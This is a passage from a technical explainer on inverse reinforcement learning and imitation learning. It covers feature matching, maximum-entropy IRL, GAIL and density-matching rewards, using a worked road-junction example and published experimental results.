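The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of *w* is at most 1. The learner's return therefore differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, this bound grows by an amount proportional to the largest approximation error.

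The feature expectations μ(π) are the sum, over state-action pairs, of occupancy times the features φ. With one feature for every state-action pair, they are the occupancy measure itself. A learner that matches the feature expectations of pooled demonstrations therefore earns the pool's average return, as with behaviour cloning. Syed and Schapire later turned the same setting into a game in which a learner that knows which features are good and which are bad can outperform the demonstrator.

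### The projection loop

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng keep track of a point μ̄, which represents the best match so far.

1. Start with any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to *w* = μ_E − μ̄, which rewards whatever the demonstrator does more of and penalises whatever the demonstrator does less of.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, and compute its feature expectations.
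4. Draw a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations, and move μ̄ to the point on it closest to μ_E.
5. Stop if μ̄ is within ε of μ_E. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each round makes progress because the new policy scores at least as well as the demonstrator under the current weights, so the line from μ̄ towards it passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ is. Every point on the line corresponds to a mixture of policies already found. The final learner picks one of these policies at random before each trip, like the earlier coin-tossing learner.

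At the junction, let the two features record whether the driver went Left and whether the driver went Right. The even mix has μ_E = (0.6, 0.4). If the loop starts from a policy that always goes Right, μ̄ is (0, 1) and the weights are (0.6, −0.6), so the best policy under those weights always goes Left. The line between (0, 1) and (1, 0) passes through (0.6, 0.4), so the loop ends with a learner that goes Left on 60% of trips and earns 6.8.

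If the loop starts from a policy that always goes Left, the first weights are (−0.4, 0.4), which give Right the higher reward. The loop again ends with 60% Left, even though the only reward it used was higher for the worse turn. The weights are corrections relative to the current mixture, and Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's reward.

They also offer a second way to finish, in which a person inspects the policies found along the way and picks one. Whatever the true weights, at least one of these policies does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε. At the junction the list contains "always Left" and "always Right", and a person who knows which road is better would pick the policy that earns 10. This works even for the uneven mix, but only because the person supplies the judgement of quality that the demonstrations lack.

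The number of demonstrations that guarantees a good match depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A success probability of 1−δ requires at most 2*k*/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2*k*/δ) trajectories. With *k* = 15 features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 1 on a maximum return of 10, about 19,000 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice.

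One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the learner in a random direction. With a few trajectories from an optimal demonstrator, the IRL learner approached the demonstrator's return. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in each visited cell and guessed in the others needed far more trajectories. The IRL learner could plan from any of the 16,384 cells once it knew the reward values of the 64 regions.

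### Careful and careless drivers

Abbeel and Ng also built a highway simulator in which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. The car can steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features record its lane, including the two off-road positions, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and they then picked a policy by inspection.

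| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions, prefers the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hits as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.234 |
| Keeps right, leaves the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Drives off the road on the right, returns to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.108 |
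| Keeps to the middle lane, ignores other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced the careless styles about as faithfully as the careful ones, because nothing in feature matching favours safe driving. When imitating the driver who tried to hit cars, it spent slightly more time in collisions than the driver did. It matched that driver's choice of lanes less well, spending 32% of the time in the middle lane compared with the driver's 47%. Abbeel and Ng specified no true reward in this experiment, so the results measure only how well the learner matched each style.

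The weights mostly make intuitive sense, but the last row is easy to misread. That driver was indifferent to other cars and hit them only because they were in the middle lane, but the learned weight on collisions is slightly positive, as if the driver slightly preferred to crash.

### The maximum-entropy model

Matching features leaves two ambiguities, because many rewards can explain a policy and many mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imperfect demonstrations make the second ambiguity unavoidable, since no single optimal policy matches them and the learner has to mix several. Methods that require the recorded behaviour to score better than the alternatives by a margin also do badly with such data, because there may be no reward under which it does.

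Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability directly to every possible trajectory. Let *f*(ζ) be the feature counts of a trajectory ζ, meaning its features summed over all its steps, and let *f̃* be the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The method chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ *P*(ζ)·log *P*(ζ), among all those whose expected feature counts equal *f̃*. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly, so this choice adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the feature counts require.

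The solution follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. With multipliers θ for the feature counts and ν for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, setting the derivative with respect to each *P*(ζ) to zero gives

−log *P*(ζ) − 1 + θ·*f*(ζ) + ν = 0.

Rearranging,

*P*(ζ) = exp(θ·*f*(ζ)) / *Z*(θ),

where *Z*(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·*f*(ζ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by *e*, about 2.72. The same distribution maximises expected reward plus entropy, so the policy that produces it is soft-optimal.

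To fit θ, the learner maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Its average per trajectory is θ·*f̃* − log *Z*(θ). The derivative of log *Z*(θ) is the model's own expected feature counts, so

gradient = *f̃* − Σ *P*(ζ)·*f*(ζ),

the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the demonstrators use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return applies. If actions have certain outcomes, the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so climbing the gradient leads to the best fit.

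At the junction, the fit starts with equal weights and predicts 50% Left. The even mix contains 60% Left, so the gradient is +0.1 for Left and −0.1 for Right. After a step of size 1, the weights differ by 0.2 and the prediction rises to 55%. The steps shrink until the prediction reaches 60%.

Large tasks have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the end and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. Each action's probability is its share of that sum. The second pass works forwards from the initial state and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

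When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the exact distribution is generally intractable, so the 2008 method approximates it by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to settings with random dynamics.

Assigning probabilities to whole trajectories avoids a flaw in models that assign them one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. An action-based model gives each of the two possible first moves 50%, then divides the shared branch's 50% equally, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. Under such a model, the most rewarding behaviour may not be the most probable. An observer could then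 infer that a route is preferred when it is popular only because it has fewer forks.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on the routes of 25 taxi drivers, whose positions they recorded by GPS over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modeled the road network around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move at an intersection. They used 22 features to describe each route by its miles on each type of road and its number of turns of each kind.

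They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The models had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
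| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model had a statistically significant lead on every measure, though its lead over the action-based models was modest. It also gave the recorded routes a higher average log-probability, −6.85 per route compared with −7.91, which makes them nearly three times as likely on geometric average.

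This is good evidence that a single set of weights can summarise how 25 people drive, but weaker evidence about poor demonstrations. The filter had already removed the most erratic trips, and to save computation the model covered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes. The score also measures agreement with the drivers, so a system that found better routes than theirs would have scored lower.

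### What the model assumes about a poor demonstration

Under the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory that earns one unit less reward than another is 37% as likely, and one that earns five units less is 0.7% as likely. All demonstrators share the same reward weights, so the model treats a poor demonstration as an unlikely slip in pursuit of the same reward.

This fits a tired taxi driver who occasionally misses an exit. It also covers some differences in skill, such as when each demonstrator has a personal noise level that divides the rewards before they enter the exponential. A noisier demonstrator makes more mistakes but still takes the better of two trajectories more often than the worse one. The better trajectory is therefore more common in the pool, whatever the mix of skilled and unskilled demonstrators.

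Demonstrator A fits this description. A's trips, 90% Left and 10% Right, imply a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, which is the true gap of 8 divided by a noise level of about 3.6. No amount of noise can explain why B goes Right on 70% of trips, because even a driver choosing at random would go Right on only half. B may want something different from A, or may wrongly believe that the right-hand road is better. The model does not include either possibility, so it treats B's preference as evidence about the shared reward.

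### The fitted reward at the junction

With separate weights for Left and Right, the model gives Left a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)), where *g* is the weight for Left minus the weight for Right. The probabilities depend only on this gap, so adding the same number to both weights doesn't change them. The model matches the data when *g* = ln(share of Left / share of Right), which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for the even mix and ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.323 for the uneven mix.

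| Source of the trips | Fitted gap | Return, soft-optimal policy | Return, greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 2.197 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Demonstrator B | −0.847 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Even mix | 0.405 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Uneven mix | −0.323 | 5.36 | 2 |

The soft-optimal policy reproduces the data, including the mistakes, and earns exactly the same return as the clone. The greedy policy takes the turn with the higher fitted reward and earns the same return as the greedy clone, because IRL has no advantage over cloning when there is only one decision and each option has its own weight. At the junction, reward learning from unlabelled data therefore helps only if the demonstrators, taken together, choose well more often than they err.

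With the even mix, the fitted gap reliably has the correct sign only if there are enough trips. The sign is wrong when Rights outnumber Lefts, which happens in about 2% of samples of 100 trips and about 17% of samples of ten.

IRL can do better than the greedy clone when different situations share features. For example, ten equally busy junctions might each offer a smooth road and a rough one. At nine of them, drivers take the smooth road 80% of the time. At the tenth, a misleading sign sends 70% of them down the rough road, so a greedy clone takes the rough road there. Across all ten junctions, drivers choose the smooth road on 75% of trips, so an IRL learner with a single weight for smoothness fits a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and takes the smooth road everywhere.

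A feature's weight then depends on the majority of choices across all the situations that share the feature. Good choices in some situations can correct bad ones in others if the features group the situations correctly. But if most drivers misjudged smoothness at eight of the ten junctions, the shared weight could carry their error over to the two where they had chosen well.

### What a reward offers that a policy does not

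Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). The taxi experiment shows why it is succinct. A separate policy for every destination would need a choice at each of 300,000 road segments, many of which no driver in the data passed on the way there. Ziebart and colleagues instead assumed that drivers have the same preferences wherever they are going, and learned one set of weights from trips to many destinations. A planner can use these weights for a new destination, or on a road that nobody in the data has driven, as long as it has the road's type, speed and number of lanes.

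People can also read the weights. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds and found, for example, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Someone who disagrees with a weight can change it and plan again, whereas a cloned network has no comparable number to change.

The main advantage of learning a reward appears when the dynamics change, so that the same action leads somewhere else. Suppose engineers rebuild the junction so that Left now leads to the old right-hand road and Right to the old left-hand one. A clone of the even mix still turns Left 60% of the time, so its return falls from 6.8 to 5.2. The greedy clone still always turns Left, so its return falls from 10 to 2. A learner that fitted its reward to the roads and knows the new layout turns Right and still earns 10.

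The learner has to attach the reward to the roads rather than the turns, but the old data don't show which one drivers preferred. Every driver who turned Left also took the left-hand road, so a preference for either explains the trips equally well. The designer decides between them by choosing the features. Adversarial IRL, a later method based on neural networks, tries to learn a reward that stays valid when the dynamics change. Even with perfect data, some rewards can't be told apart from behaviour alone. The guarantee from feature matching doesn't resolve this, because it covers the learner's return in the original environment, not the accuracy of the weights.

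The learner also needs to know the new dynamics, or be able to explore them, before it can plan. A mistaken reward transfers to the new dynamics just as a correct one does. Trained on the uneven mix, the reward learner assigns more reward to the old right-hand road, plans a route to it through the rebuilt junction, and earns 2 again. The greedy clone of the same data still turns Right, which now happens to lead to the better road, and earns 10.

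## Density matching and generative adversarial imitation learning

At the junction, the learner produced by IRL followed by soft-optimal planning turned Left exactly as often as the pool did. Ho and Ermon proved a general version of this result. If IRL can return any cost function, and the learner then minimises that cost while keeping its entropy high, the learner has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrations.

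They noted that people who use IRL often want only the policy, yet many IRL algorithms solve a full RL problem each time they adjust the cost. If the result is a policy that matches the demonstrations' occupancy measure anyway, they reasoned, a program might as well search for that policy directly. They developed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to perform this search.

### From a learned cost to a matched density

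Ho and Ermon start from a version of maximum-entropy IRL that handles random outcomes. It measures how unpredictable a policy is by its causal entropy, H(π), the expected discounted sum of −log π(*a*|*s*) along a trajectory. Let ρ_π be the learner's occupancy measure and ρ_E that of the demonstrations. For a given cost function *c*, the RL step finds the policy that minimises expected cost minus entropy,

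Σ ρ_π(*s*,*a*)·*c*(*s*,*a*) − H(π).

The IRL step looks for a cost function that is low for the demonstrations and high for other policies. It maximises

min over π of [Σ ρ_π·*c* − H(π)] − Σ ρ_E·*c* − ψ(*c*),

where ψ is a regulariser, a convex function that penalises some cost functions more than others. Some penalty is necessary in practice, because a fully flexible cost function would overfit a finite dataset.

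Both steps involve the same quantity. A valid occupancy measure determines its policy, so the entropy can be a function of ρ, and collecting the terms gives

*L*(ρ,*c*) = Σ (ρ − ρ_E)·*c* − H(ρ) − ψ(*c*).

IRL finds the *c* for which the minimum of *L* over ρ is largest, and RL then finds the ρ at that minimum.

Now reverse the order, and look for the ρ for which the maximum of *L* over *c* is smallest. For a fixed ρ, the largest value of Σ (ρ − ρ_E)·*c* − ψ(*c*) over all cost functions depends only on the difference ρ − ρ_E. Mathematicians call this largest value the convex conjugate of ψ and write it ψ*. The reversed problem is therefore to minimise

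ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Swapping the maximum and the minimum does not change the answer here, although it can in general, because *L* is convex in ρ and concave in *c*, and the valid occupancy measures form a convex, closed and bounded set. Entropy is also strictly concave, so only one ρ minimises *L* at the chosen cost, and both procedures give the same policy. IRL followed by RL therefore finds the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to that of the demonstrations, where ψ* measures the distance and policies with higher entropy get a bonus. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, although the later experiments mostly use continuous ones.

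### Costs as prices

If ψ is constant, it penalises nothing. Any mismatch between ρ_π and ρ_E then makes ψ* infinite, because IRL can multiply the cost of the mismatch by an ever larger number. The problem becomes

maximise H(ρ) subject to ρ(*s*,*a*) = ρ_E(*s*,*a*) for every state-action pair.

Only the demonstrators' occupancy measure satisfies these constraints, so the solution is known in advance, but the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints give the costs *c*(*s*,*a*). The cost of a state-action pair has to rise if the learner visits it more often than the demonstrators did, and fall if the learner visits it less often. At the right costs, the learner that minimises cost minus entropy visits each pair exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

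Searching for the multipliers is, in optimisation terms, the dual of the matching problem, so IRL is a dual of density matching. Classic algorithms such as Ziebart and colleagues' can be understood as dual ascent. Each round solves an RL problem with the current multipliers, then adjusts them.

For the even mix, the correct reward at the junction is 0.405 higher for Left than for Right, the same gap that maximum-entropy IRL fitted.

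### What follows for pooled demonstrations

The proof holds for the occupancy measure of any policy, however poor, and the visit counts of a pool of demonstrations also match the occupancy measure of some policy. With unrestricted costs, unlimited data and entropy-regularised optimisation, reward learning and density matching therefore give the same policy. This policy copies the mixture and earns the pool's average return, as an ideal behaviour clone does.

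The equivalence also shows two ways reward learning can do better or worse than copying. The learner can optimise the fitted reward greedily, without the entropy bonus, or it can use a restricted cost class that applies preferences from one situation to another, as the single weight for smoothness did.

Real learners match the demonstrations only approximately. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a simple bound for this case. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner's return can fall short of the demonstrators' by at most ε/(1−γ), where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the demonstrators' normalised occupancy measures. The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning is ε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the average difference in action probabilities in the states that the demonstrators visit. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the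 bounds are 0.1 and 10. The extra factor for cloning allows for compounding errors, whereas an occupancy measure already includes the effects of any drift into unfamiliar states. The same calculation also limits how far the learner's return can exceed the demonstrators', so a learner that matches the pool closely cannot do much better than it.

### Three regularisers

A constant regulariser requires exact matching, which fails with finite data. In a large environment, the recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and all others have a recorded frequency of zero. Exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any of these other pairs, including those missing only by chance.

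A regulariser can instead restrict costs to some class by being zero inside the class and infinite outside it. The distance ψ* is then the largest amount by which the learner's expected cost exceeds the demonstrators' for any cost in the class. If the class consists of weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, ψ* is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of feature expectations, and minimising it gives Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, as in Syed and Schapire's setting, ψ* is the largest amount by which the learner's expectation for any single feature exceeds the demonstrators'.

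Restricted classes of cost functions make large problems manageable, but they may not contain one that explains the demonstrators' behaviour. For example, a learner whose features record only the car's lane could match the drivers' time in each lane while hitting other cars.

Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any cost function with negative values. It charges each demonstrated pair the penalty

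*g*(*c*) = −*c* − log(1 − *e*ᶜ),

and averages these penalties over the demonstrations. The penalty grows without limit as the cost of a demonstrated pair rises towards zero, so demonstrated behaviour has to stay cheap. To find the resulting distance, substitute this regulariser into the definition of ψ*. The contribution of each pair is

(ρ_π − ρ_E)·*c* − ρ_E·*g*(*c*) = ρ_π·*c* + ρ_E·log(1 − *e*ᶜ).

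Writing *D* for *e*ᶜ, which lies between 0 and 1, gives

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over *D* of Σ [ρ_π·log *D* + ρ_E·log(1 − *D*)].

This is the score of a discriminator that outputs *D*(*s*,*a*), its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrations. The best possible discriminator outputs ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). With that value, the score is, apart from a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

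KL(ρ_π‖*m*) + KL(ρ_E‖*m*), where *m* = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2.

(The usual definition divides this sum by two.) The divergence is zero only if the two occupancy measures are equal, so minimising it again means copying the pool exactly. Unlike the constant regulariser, it gives a small mismatch a small penalty, so the learner can approach the demonstrations gradually. The same construction works for other divergences, each corresponding to a different way of scoring the discriminator.

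### How the algorithm works

GAIL takes its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates data, such as images, and another is trained to distinguish the generated data from real data. In GAIL, the policy and the environment together generate state-action pairs. The algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
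2. Adjust the discriminator so that it better distinguishes these pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Use log *D*(*s*,*a*) as the cost of each pair, and change the policy slightly to reduce its expected total cost.

The cost is lowest for pairs that look like demonstrations. Step 3 uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, because the estimated direction of improvement is noisy.

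With an ideal discriminator, the numbers at the junction are easy to calculate. For the even mix they are as follows.

| Learner's share of Left | *D* for Left | *D* for Right | Cheaper turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.56 | Left |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.20 | Right |

A learner that starts by turning Left 50% of the time turns Left more often until it reaches 60%. At 90% it would drive exactly like demonstrator A and earn 9.2, but it would turn Left more often than the pool does. The discriminator would then give Right a higher reward than Left, and training would bring the learner back to 60%.

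The full objective subtracts the policy's entropy multiplied by a weight λ. The theoretical result uses λ = 1, which would move the learner away from the pool's proportions, to 53% Left for the even mix and 47% for the uneven one. This would lower the return in one case and raise it in the other, because the entropy bonus pushes the policy towards equal proportions regardless of which turn is better. In practice, Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in every task but one.

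### Nine control tasks

They tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three were small, classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the others used the physics simulator MuJoCo for a reaching arm and several running or walking bodies. For each task, they trained one expert with TRPO on the true cost, then sampled trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs from it. The learners did not see the costs. They compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and two apprenticeship methods that used restricted cost classes.

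GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. The table gives mean returns on six of the tasks with the smallest dataset, along with those of feature matching, an apprenticeship method.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
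| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,052 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | not tested | −67 | −4 |

Behavioral cloning caught up on some tasks with more data, but on Humanoid it stayed below 60% of expert performance even with 240 trajectories, while GAIL matched the expert with 80. On Ant, both apprenticeship learning methods did worse than random actions, which fits the warning about overly narrow cost classes.

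Reacher was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scored −43, while cloning came fairly close to the expert. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's result to −32. Ho and Ermon also write that GAIL always did best on the three classic tasks, but in their detailed scores feature matching was slightly ahead in three of the four Mountain Car settings and in one Acrobot setting, by margins well within the noise.

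These experiments show that GAIL can copy a good demonstrator from few recordings. They don't test pooled demonstrations, because each dataset came from a single trained expert.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps in the environment. Training took 25 million steps for most of the running tasks and 75 million for Humanoid, about as many as it took to train the expert on the true cost function. At 20 steps per second, a physical robot would need about two weeks to take 25 million steps. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to save some of this time.

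### Why the discriminator is not a reusable reward

GAIL trains its policy on costs from the discriminator, but if training succeeds, a new learner could not learn the task from the final costs. The ideal discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every pair, since it can no longer distinguish the learner from the demonstrations, and the cost is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 everywhere. A new learner trained on this cost would have no reason to prefer either turn at the junction. In a task that can end early, it would learn only to keep the task going.

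The discriminator's output is useful during training because it corrects the current policy, much like the changing weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection loop. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *f-IRL* that adversarial methods therefore discard their reward once training has converged.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, described a discriminator that retains a usable cost. Suppose the program can calculate the probability *q*(ζ) that the current learner produces a trajectory ζ. The discriminator can then estimate the probability that ζ came from the demonstrations as

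exp(−*c*(ζ))/*Z* ÷ [exp(−*c*(ζ))/*Z* + *q*(ζ)],

where only the cost *c* and the constant *Z* are learned. This estimate is correct when exp(−*c*(ζ))/*Z* equals the probability of ζ in the demonstrations, whatever the learner is doing. The best cost function therefore stays the same as the learner improves. Finn and colleagues proved that training such a discriminator together with the policy optimises the same objective as maximum-entropy IRL. At the junction, after training on the even mix, the output would be 0.5 for both turns, but the costs inside the discriminator would still differ by 0.405.

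Fu, Luo and Levine built on this idea in 2017 with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which applies the special discriminator to single steps instead of whole trajectories. They also addressed the ambiguity that arises because adding γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Demonstrations therefore can't determine whether the true reward includes such a term. Through this term, a learned reward may include effects of the old dynamics, for example that turning Left leads to a good road, and then mislead a learner after the road layout changes. AIRL uses one network for a reward that depends only on the state and another for the Φ term. If the true reward also depends only on the state, then under suitable conditions the reward network can recover it up to a constant.

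Ni and colleagues propose a different solution, f-IRL. It trains a policy on the current reward, uses a discriminator to estimate where the demonstrators' state visits differ from the learner's, and then updates a separate reward network. The updates stop once the visits match, leaving a reward that can be used to train new policies. On four running tasks, policies trained from scratch on rewards that f-IRL learned from one demonstration earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return.

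Another experiment tested whether learned rewards transfer to a changed body. The demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged ant running forward, and the learner was an ant with two legs disabled and shrunk. GAIL's policy scored −30 when copied to the new body. Training on learned rewards gave 130 with AIRL, 141 with f-IRL and 146 with maximum-entropy IRL, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. The learned rewards were useful on the new body, but gave less than half the return from training on the true reward.

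AIRL was less reliable elsewhere in their experiments, never exceeding 19% of the expert's return on the four running tasks despite extensive tuning. All the demonstrations in these tests also came from trained experts. A reusable reward learned from a pool of demonstrations would still reflect the majority's preferences under the new dynamics, as the fitted reward did at the rebuilt junction.

### Rewarding common behaviour directly

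Other methods first estimate how densely the demonstrations cover each part of the state-action space, then use this estimate as a fixed reward. This reward doesn't fade during training, and learning it requires no adversary.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Density Matching Reward Learning*, look for the reward function *R* that maximises

Σ μ̂(*s*,*a*)·*R*(*s*,*a*) subject to ‖*R*‖ ≤ 1,

where μ̂ is the estimated density. The sum is largest when *R* points in the same direction as μ̂, so the best reward is simply the density divided by its length. For the even mix this gives 0.83 for Left and 0.55 for Right, and for the uneven mix 0.59 and 0.81. A learner that maximises this reward always goes Left in the first case and always goes Right in the second.

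For continuous tasks, Choi and colleagues add a penalty that makes the reward smooth. They tested the method in a driving simulator with three styles: safe driving at 36 kilometres per hour, fast driving at 72, and tailgating. With thirty recordings of each style, the car drove without collisions on the training road, while three other IRL methods crashed in 12.5% to 78% of trials. On a larger five-lane track, the car averaged at most 0.1 collisions per minute, compared with 1.1 to 4 for the other methods.

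Choi and colleagues learned a separate reward for each style. Pooling the safe and fast recordings would probably have given a reward with one peak near each style's speed, and the height of each peak would have depended on how many recordings of that style were in the pool. They also proved that if the density estimate is accurate, the estimated reward scores the demonstrated behaviour almost as highly as a reward based on the true density would, but the theorem doesn't connect either reward to what the drivers wanted.

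This matters when demonstrations vary in quality, because mistakes can be common. For example, beginners may often hover above an object for several seconds before grasping it. Many of the recorded time steps then show the hovering position, which gives it a high density, so a learner that maximises density may hover instead of finishing the task. Neither method that uses density as the reward can distinguish this wasted time from useful time.

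Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, use the logarithm of the density instead, together with an entropy bonus. Their starting point is the identity

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_π·log ρ_E + H(ρ_π),

in which H(ρ_π) is the entropy of the whole occupancy measure, not only of the action choices. Maximising the log-density plus this entropy therefore minimises a divergence from the demonstrations. At the junction, the entropy term keeps the learner at exactly 60% Left for the even mix. Without it, the learner would always take the more common turn.

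The method first trains a neural network to learn the density from the recordings, then uses an RL algorithm to train the policy with the network's output as a fixed reward. This avoids alternating between training the policy and training a discriminator, which can be unstable. However, the entropy of an occupancy measure is hard to calculate, so Kim and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it that may be loose.

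With a single full-length demonstration, the better of the two versions roughly matched the expert on all five MuJoCo tasks. On Humanoid it scored 5,305, compared with 5,417 for the expert and 204 for GAIL. The other version, which used a different density model, failed on Ant because its model had false peaks and the policy converged on them. With a fixed reward, no discriminator corrects such an error as the policy exploits it.

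One of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows how a learner trained with a density reward can outperform the demonstrator. When they removed the part of the entropy bonus that encourages varied states, the HalfCheetah learner's return rose from 4,511 to 5,658, compared with the expert's 4,142. Its actions also became less like the expert's. The researchers attribute such gains to the learner concentrating on the expert's most likely trajectories.

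This resembles lowering a clone's temperature and has the same weakness. The expert usually ran fast, so on four of the five tasks the estimated density was higher for states with greater forward speed. If most of the recordings had come from a slow runner, the density would have been higher for states with lower speed.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the demonstrations, so it is very large if the learner almost never does something the demonstrators did. Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), averages log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's own behaviour, so it is very large if the learner does something the demonstrators almost never did.

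If the learner can represent any policy, the choice of divergence does not affect the final result, because forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence all reach zero when the learner copies the pool exactly. The results differ when the learner cannot copy it exactly. Finn and colleagues explain that a limited model that maximises likelihood, and therefore minimises forward KL, spreads over all the peaks in the data and may put much of its probability in the gaps between them. Reverse KL tends to concentrate the model on some of the peaks. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single-peaked policy trained with reverse KL passes on one side instead of steering into the obstacle.

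Picking a side is a clear improvement if both sides are equally good, but it is risky if one is worse. Suppose the learner at the junction can use only deterministic policies, which always take the same turn. The divergences for the uneven mix are as follows.

| Divergence | Always Left | Always Right |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.868 | 0.545 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.524 | 0.348 |

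Forward KL is infinite for both policies, because each gives zero probability to a turn that appears in the data. Reverse KL is −ln 0.42 = 0.868 for Left and −ln 0.58 = 0.545 for Right, so the learner picks Right, the more common turn, and earns 2. For the even mix, reverse KL is 0.511 for Left and 0.916 for Right, so the learner picks Left and earns 10.

The same arithmetic applies to larger tasks. If the data form well-separated clusters and the learner can copy any one of them, copying a cluster that contains a share *w* of the data gives a reverse KL of −ln *w*. The learner minimizes this by copying the largest cluster, whether the best or the worst demonstrators produced it.

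### Matching the states the demonstrators visit

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) investigated why adversarial methods outperform cloning when demonstrations are scarce, and identified two differences. First, cloning minimises the forward KL between the demonstrators' and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states in the data, whereas adversarial methods also make the learner visit the same states as the demonstrators. Second, adversarial methods use divergences that favour concentrating on the peaks of the demonstrators' distribution.

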